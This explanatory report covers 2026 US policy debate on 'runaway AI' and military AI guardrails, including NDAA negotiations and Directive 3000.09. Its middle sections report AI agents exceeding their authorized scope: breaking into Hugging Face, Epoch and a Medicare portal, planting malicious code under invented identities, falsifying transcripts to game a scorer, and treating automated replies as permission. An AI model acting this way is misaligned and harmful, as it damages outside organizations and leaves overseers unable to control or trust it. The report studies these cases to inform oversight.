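# "Runaway AI" in US policy debate and the guardrails proposed for military AI

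## What "runaway AI" means in the debate over the US military

In American politics, "runaway AI" loosely means an artificial intelligence system that acts, or improves itself, beyond what the people responsible for it can direct or stop. In 2026 members of Congress began to raise this danger in relation to the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). They asked for guardrails, meaning rules, technical limits or procedures that keep an AI system within what its operators have authorized. The immediate cause was the behavior of AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or other software. In July 2026 agents in a test laboratory at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers store and share models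 and data.

On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc." The argument reached the Pentagon in mid-September, just after Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and several rival executives backed him. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, disagreed. He said that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for its economy as much as for its armed forces, and that the country must not lose.

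Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, was among the critics of that position. He argued that an AI that gets loose, breaks into websites and damages the systems it finds endangers the Pentagon as much as any other organization. He added that the Pentagon knows how to assess risks but has so far avoided responsibility for this one. In the same week, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called on Congress to pass AI legislation immediately. President Trump agreed with Meink and held that advanced AI will stay under human control. This account comes from Népszava, a Hungarian newspaper that retold a Politico story, so it is fair evidence of what the politicians argued but not a reliable source for their exact words.

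### Four meanings of one phrase

The people in that exchange were talking about somewhat different problems. Blumenthal had in mind software that breaks into computer systems. The legislation Jeffries wanted would, according to Népszava, add new review procedures and put human judgment at the center of what autonomous systems decide, language that comes from a longer argument about weapons. Meink was talking about a race between countries. The idea of an AI that improves itself until nobody can control it is in the background of all three. A rule that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for another.

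An agent that exceeds its authorized scope does something its operators never allowed, usually while pursuing a goal they set. A military agent can do this without controlling a weapon. For example, an agent assigned to reconcile spare-parts records on a Pentagon network might find that the figures it needs are in a database it has no right to open, and get in with a password somebody left in a file. This case is hypothetical, but the Pentagon is moving toward the conditions for it. The Senate committee's version of this year's defense policy bill directs the creation of a department-wide system for deploying agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable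 with agents.

The spare-parts agent stays in its original environment, which makes it the more plausible near-term case. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that escapes its original environment and gathers resources for itself from one that an institution deploys properly but that then pursues its task past the limits its operators intended. Writing in June, they judged that escape and independent survival required abilities that current systems had not fully shown, while the second case required no new abilities. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later narrows the gap they described, though breaking out of a test still falls some way short of surviving independently.

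Weapons and targeting systems can act too quickly or in too great a number for people to check them, even when they work as intended. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that the advantage of AI extends to "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it." A faster targeting cycle shortens the time between seeing a target and striking it, which is when people check the decision. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* reports that the Air Force wants special operations forces to be able to use thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons (drones that destroy themselves on the target) by 2032. If a few hundred of them flew in one raid and each selected its own target,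 no staff could review every selection.

Speed is only part of this. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, also found that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. An officer with ten minutes to review a proposed target may spend ten seconds on it.

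Of the meanings of "runaway AI," an AI that improves itself beyond control has the least to do with what the Pentagon is doing now, and any military example has to be hypothetical. A program that defends a network might have permission to retrain itself on each new attack. While retraining, it could rewrite the rules that limit which machines it may shut off, and keep changing faster than its makers can audit it. The Pentagon gets its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) largely from commercial companies, so a self-improving system would more likely appear first in a company's laboratory and reach the armed forces through a contract.

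"Runaway AI" can mean a race between governments and companies that nobody can slow, even if no machine malfunctions. Each side argues that it cannot slow down while the other continues. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital official, made the military version of this argument on 23 September, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. It may be possible to slow the race. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Chinese officials appear more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear arms or missile defense.

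### Misuse and ordinary error

The same speeches and bills often cover two other problems that are not runaway AI in any sense. One is misuse, in which the system works as directed and the people using it are at fault, as when an agency uses AI to monitor its own citizens' communications. In *Gillibrand Statement On Secretary Hegseth’s Rejection Of AI Guardrails* (February 2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York objected to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in a single sentence. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* listed a similar mix of guardrails that might enter the defense bill: bans on autonomous systems that kill without human authorization, on spying on Americans and on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

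There is a political reason for grouping these concerns. Good Morning America describes the end of the Pentagon's previous AI contract as a public fight over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lawmakers took up both issues. But the concerns need different remedies. Tight limits on what an agent can reach will not stop an official with full access from misusing it, and a surveillance ban will not stop an agent from opening a database on its own initiative.

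The other is ordinary targeting error, such as a strike on a building that changed hands after the last photograph. Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. But the boundary between such errors and runaway AI is not sharp. If software repeats one wrong inference across two hundred targets before anybody notices, the error is ordinary, but the inability to stop it in time is what people mean by a system acting faster than they can check. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited preventing civilian harm as one reason for demanding "meaningful constraints" on military AI, a demand that covers misuse, error and runaway systems.

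### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers mostly avoid the word "runaway" and write about loss of control, but they disagree on what that means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that two of the most carefully negotiated ones differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control." A coding agent that wipes a database against instructions fits the European definition but falls well short of the report's.

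The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal introduced with the Republican senator Josh Hawley in 2025, counts an AI system as out of control if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," alters its own safety constraints without authorization, or subverts shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets that definition of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower one, which excludes a break-in that ends once the company notices and stops its agents. The term could also cause confusion within the armed forces, because Pentagon documents have long used it for other things, including an adversary seizing a weapon and a mishap in air combat.

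Stix and colleagues proposed to treat the matter as one of degree, and their scale is useful here:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

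They arrived at these by reading 130 works and identifying 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using the estimated cost as a proxy for both. A scenario's score is 100 × log10(cost in dollars) ÷ log10(550 trillion), so the $550 trillion that they assign to extinction scores 100, and each tenfold rise in cost adds about 7 points. Deviation ends at $1.4 billion, a score of 62. That limit is the minimum loss, adjusted for inflation, for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event in a 2011 federal assessment.

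All 12 scenarios are above the line. The least expensive cost $30 billion, and four ended in human extinction. The concrete scenarios in the literature therefore describe catastrophes, while an agent that escapes its limits and gets caught is a deviation. People who want to play down the July incident can correctly say that it was nowhere near the scale researchers fear. Those who want to act on it can answer that a deviation is the only degree of runaway AI from which people can learn without suffering great harm.

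The scale has weaknesses that matter more for military AI than for most uses. It uses one cost estimate for both axes, so the graph effectively has only one dimension. Its $1.4 billion threshold is also the highest in the federal assessment, which set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent did $500 million of damage to a power station, the Department of Homeland Security would count it as a national-level event, but Stix and colleagues would count it as a deviation. Money is also a poor measure of the harm from a mistaken airstrike. A strike that killed twenty people would be grave, but its economic cost would almost certainly fall below $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy.

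With those reservations, the meanings can be placed on the scale. An agent that exceeds its scope is normally a deviation, but it becomes a bounded loss of control if it damages networks on which many other systems depend or copies itself to places its operators cannot reach. A weapon that acts faster than its supervisors can respond could make a single wrong strike, which is a deviation if judged by cost alone, or fire a salvo that starts or widens a war, which is a bounded loss of control (one of the 12 scenarios is a large war). Self-improvement beyond control ranges from a bounded to a strict loss of control. It is at least bounded, more or less by definition, because an easy fix would mean that control was never lost.

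The race has no separate place on the scale but pushes the other dangers up it, as militaries give AI systems more access and authority for fear that a rival will do so first. Stix and colleagues call the end point a "state of vulnerability," in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability that one malfunction could set off a loss of control. They think society will probably reach that state unless it deliberately manages these pressures. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't assign a probability to any particular scenario.

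### What the Pentagon already uses

How much this matters depends on how widely the armed forces use AI, and that use has grown quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models, has up to 2 million users a week by Stanley's count. Before it, he told the same audience, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI. Both figures come from an official who was promoting the platform, and they don't separate people who run agents from those who ask a chatbot to edit a memo.

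Frontier models have also entered classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems, and Senator Warren's office complained that the department had released almost no detail about the terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had agreed a few days earlier to let the military use its Gemini model for all lawful purposes. By March the armed forces had used Anthropic's tools in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Maven began in 2017 as a project to have software find objects in drone footage, and it now helps commands identify targets.

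The largest sums are for autonomous weapons, and most of that money is still a request. The Cipher Brief puts the Pentagon's investment in AI and autonomous weapons at $55 billion. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, presumably much the same money, and another $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It put both requests into reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November, Senate appropriators offered much less through the regular budget: $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against drones, including an additional $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. The Air Force's plan calls for at least 500 drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, and 500 of a cheaper uncrewed aircraft, by 2032. The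 large autonomous force is therefore some years off, but the Pentagon already has the office software, and agents for it are on the way.

### How a guardrail becomes law

Almost every proposal to restrain military AI ends up tied to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy and authorizes its spending each year (separate appropriations provide the money). Congress treats the NDAA as a bill that has to pass, which makes it attractive to anyone whose own bill would not. Axios reported that Senate Democrats had settled on it by March as the place for AI guardrails. Separate legislation looked unlikely to pass. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said in July that he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed in the current Congress, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of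 strategy on AI* (2026).

Each chamber's armed services committee writes a version of the defense bill and sends it to the floor, the two chambers negotiate a compromise, both vote on it, and the president signs it, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Compromise versions tend to attract votes from both parties. Last year's passed the House by 312 to 112 on 10 December, with 115 Democrats in favor and 94 against, according to Roll Call (2025).

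This year's defense bill has had a less smooth passage. The House committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 to 12, but on 22 July the full House passed it by only 216 to 212, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2026), which posts the roll calls. (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the tally as 219 to 206, which does not match the roll call.) Democratic opposition centered on the price, the war with Iran and cooperation with Israel, according to FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026), so the narrow margin should not be read as a verdict on AI. The bill's AI provisions also have competing aims. They would set up a program to report and track AI incidents, and a framework to get new models onto Pentagon systems faster.

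The Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9 on 12 June. On 14 July a motion to open debate on the floor won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of funding. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with one that had still only cleared a Senate committee. Negotiators can still reach a compromise if the Senate never passes its own version, as they did for fiscal 2025.

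In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. The current Congress then returned for its lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the swearing-in of new members, with the NDAA unfinished. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) ranks total defense spending as the hardest point of dispute, followed by Iran. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that he expected the NDAA and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time." If he is right, the AI provisions won't be settled until the spending dispute is.

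Negotiations were still going on as of 4 December, and the table shows where the main bills stood on that date. The Senate bill's number comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, and the plans for Gillibrand's bill come from Responsible Statecraft.

| Bill | Sponsor | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 NDAA, House version (H.R. 8800) | House Armed Services Committee | House vote, 22 July 2026 | Passed the House; compromise under negotiation |
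| Fiscal 2027 NDAA, Senate version (S. 4784) | Senate Armed Services Committee | Committee vote, 12 June 2026 | Out of committee; motion to open floor debate failed on 14 July |
| AI Guardrails Act | Sen. Elissa Slotkin (D-Mich.) | March 2026 | Introduced |
| Bill on high-consequence military uses of AI, such as nuclear command and lethal targeting | Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (D-N.Y.) | 2026 | Proposed; Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as an NDAA amendment |
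| Bill to pause advanced AI development | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) | 23 September 2026 | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | 2025 | Introduced |

The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill in the table that has not become law by then expires. Supporters can reintroduce the same texts a day later under Democratic majorities, which gives Democrats who want strict guardrails some reason not to settle for weak ones in December. Waiting is also risky for them, because Trump will still be able to veto bills, and he is less likely to veto a guardrail if it is part of a defense bill he wants to sign.

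## How AI agents have gone beyond their instructions

Most of the incidents behind the 2026 debate follow the same course. Someone gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent meets an obstacle, often because the task is much harder than its operators realized or has no solution. The agent keeps trying until it finds an unintended way to reach the goal, which may involve another organization's computers, and its operators notice only afterward. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, so the agents had been instructed to break into something, but they attacked systems they did not have permission to attack.

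### The Hugging Face break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent had to get into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw offers no way into 30 to 40% of the targets.

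Some of the stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in shared internal software. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

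The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and almost two months after one of its teams first saw agents using a message board.

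The natural guess is that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded that this was mostly not the reason. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. What held them back was a belief, picked up from the published paper on ExploitGym, that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60 had the scorer as their main interest, while roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. (An AI model did this sorting, and METR had no time to check it in detail.)

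The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes the agents' long and pointless effort to satisfy a check that didn't exist. In both explanations, the agents were trying to score well on the test, and Hugging Face was incidental to that goal.

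The agents seem to have known that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to join. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though the email would have been sent through a computer the agents had already broken into. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

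Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). But an intruder can steal a company's credentials and compromise its servers without intending any damage.

OpenAI traces the behavior to training. Models learn partly by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks. They sometimes earn the reward in ways the designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training rewarded some of this probing. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of other training that taught agents to work in teams. OpenAI also says the behavior arose because the agents almost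 never gave up on tasks that looked impossible and because they took on goals from one another. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

These two reports are limited as evidence. OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry and could remove confidential details, although METR did not take payment and noted no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledges that it could not rule out that the model had deceived it. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, which made some of the evidence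 unreliable. The falsifications METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

### Other incidents

The Hugging Face breach was the largest of these cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the same agents had also reached other outside organizations' systems. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests and that one had broken into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

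Late in July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during its own cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet when it was supposed to be sealed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts this case and another that should interest governments more because it involved a government system. In September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public.

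In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counted five cases in July and August disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross wrote that agents from each company had left their test environments and reached real organizations. The evidence for the Meta case is weaker than for the others because it comes from this article, which was published on a minor news site.

In October Trajectory Labs, an outside research company, told agents running on a Google model to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. The problems did not exist. The researchers had deliberately made the task impossible, and their instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 agents went to Epoch's live website and looked for administrators' credentials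 and confidential grading records. Some posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, several agents recognized that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

Epoch opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff and received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian retelling of a report by the security site BleepingComputer, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

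On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behavior came from training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If so, a safety measure caused the problem, unlike in the usual cases, where an agent faces an obstacle or an impossible task.

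Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the July events "significant loss of control" in the same newspaper. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the events are only a deviation. Both descriptions are fair, because Russell was describing what the agents took over, while the scale measures the harm that resulted.

### What the UK institute measured

Individual incidents give little idea of how often AI agents go beyond their instructions. The best attempts to measure this come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. In July it reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks at least occasionally tried to cheat by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios'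 *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A week later AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

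AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that companies add to detect and block hacking. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

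The overall figure of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, is of little use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The 9 Mythos 5 runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A different first run might have produced a very different total.

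AISI designed its next study to look for this behavior. It tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, in a simulation with no connection to live systems. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on, against targets outside the scope of its assignment. The older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. The cyber classifiers were again off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

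Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask a human may therefore not be enough, because the outcome depends on whether a human is really there and on what the agent treats as approval.

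The percentages measure skill as well as willingness. A model that tries to plant malicious code and fails isn't counted as completing an attack, so part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra could reflect better hacking. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in other unauthorized activities, such as creating false identities. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and therefore behaved differently.

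### Why these are not rates for deployed systems

AISI measured the 29.2% rate on tasks that consist of hacking, after removing a layer of protection that ordinary users cannot remove, so the figure is not the chance that an agent in an office will attack a stranger's software. OpenAI had likewise run its July tests without the safeguards that surround its public products. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. These are OpenAI's own results, and the hundredfold drop applies to one kind of test, so dividing AISI's 29.2% by a hundred would not give Astra's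 real rate.

OpenAI maintains that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI also simulated how both models would behave on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra drew 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, which also has an interest in the subject because it sells software security, criticizes OpenAI in that piece for leaving the less flattering British findings out of its launch announcement.

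The two sets of results can both be right, even though they rank the models in opposite order. In everyday coding work, Astra may go wrong in fewer than one task in a thousand, about half as often as its predecessor. On a hard hacking assignment without filters, it may go wrong several times as often as its predecessor.

The Pentagon's users are likely to include both officers who resemble OpenAI's ordinary customers, such as one who asks an agent to summarize a contract, and military cyber teams. A cyber team is one of the few customers with a good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse to hack, and its working conditions could be much more like AISI's tests. The public doesn't know which safeguards the Pentagon keeps in its classified systems.

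### Careless testing, or a tendency in the agents

A skeptic can explain much of this record by human error. Anthropic's agents reached three organizations because someone mistakenly connected a test to the internet. OpenAI gave its agents impossible exercises, left its usual safeguards off and failed to act on early warnings. AISI gave its agents internet access and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that led them to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Trajectory Labs ordered its agents never to stop. The errors have continued. In a test that AISI published on 1 December, a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

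The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and AISI is a government body with no product to advertise.

Human error explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Models behaved differently under the same conditions. In AISI's simulation, the rate of completed attacks varied by model from zero to 29.2%. Astra still sometimes attacked forbidden targets after clearer instructions reduced the scope for misunderstanding. In AISI's July runs, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The agents in the Hugging Face attack often noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

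This evidence suggests that capable agents have a real tendency to pursue a goal past its limits, but the tendency is not fixed. Some agents in July saw what the others were doing and did not join in. If different instructions and software can cut the behavior a hundredfold, it depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI's account of training also implies that the behavior is partly learned, so developers may be able to reduce it through training, or may increase it by accident.

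CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company itself blamed a failure of alignment (making a model's behavior match what its developers want) as much as a failure of security. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it is less comfortable for the Pentagon. If careless testing were the only cause, well-configured networks would solve the problem. But if agents also tend to use whatever openings they find, one wrong setting on a very large network may be enough to cause a failure, and agents are getting better at finding such settings. In the December test, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The models were doing what AISI had asked, so the test measured their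 ability, not whether they would exceed their orders.

### AI that improves itself

None of these incidents involved an AI system that redesigned itself. The agents in July became more capable as a group by building and sharing tools, but METR and OpenAI describe no agent that altered its own underlying model. The evidence on self-improvement comes from the AI companies' research departments and is more mixed than the phrase "runaway AI" suggests.

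In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Real research is more complicated, since AI also speeds up work that people lead, but the calculation shows why a system can take over a quarter of the work without doubling the speed.

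In a September paper, Cunningham and others reached a related conclusion about feedback loops, in which better AI helps people build still better AI. They judged that these loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. For example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 5%, which brings another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20% and then run out. In a self-sustaining loop, each gain would bring a larger one, and progress would keep accelerating without further help from outside. The situation could change, since the share of work that Claude leads went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. As of late 2026, though, this form of runaway AI remains a forecast, whereas there are already recorded cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

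### The missing military case

As of 4 December 2026, no US military AI system was publicly known to have gone beyond its instructions in the way these agents did. Any conclusion about Pentagon networks drawn from the July break-in is therefore an inference.

The lack of public reports of such incidents on classified systems is close to no evidence either way. In the known cases, Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to speak up, a prime minister confirmed the breach in Australia, and AISI and the companies chose to publish. If an agent opened the wrong database on a classified network, there might be no outside victim, and the people who discovered it could be breaking the law by talking about it. A serious incident would be harder to hide on GenAI.mil because it has so many users, so the lack of reports there is somewhat stronger evidence that none has happened.

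Another, more innocent explanation is that the armed forces have had chatbots for longer than agents, so agents have had less opportunity to exceed their orders. The incident-reporting program in the House defense bill would at least start a record before agents become common, though the public might not see any of it.

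## Rules that keep certain decisions with people

The Pentagon's oldest guardrail for AI is a 2012 rule that keeps certain decisions about weapons with people. It long predates the agents behind this year's incidents. How much such a rule helps against runaway AI depends on whether the person formally responsible for a decision actually makes it, and whether the rule covers the system that goes wrong.

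### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is a Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons from design to use in combat and classifies them by who picks the target.

A weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only a single target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The directive defines such a group narrowly, as a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. A missile that an officer sends against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone with orders to hit any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, though the two may carry similar software.

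A weapon's classification depends partly on how troops use it. A missile that finds its own target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it so that the selected target is very likely the only one in its view. Tan (2026) sees a critical gap here because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan argues for updating the definitions without starting again.

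The people in charge of either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise the judgment beforehand, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. So the weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

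A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and plans. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials examine results. By then, someone must have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the actual system and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions,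 surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

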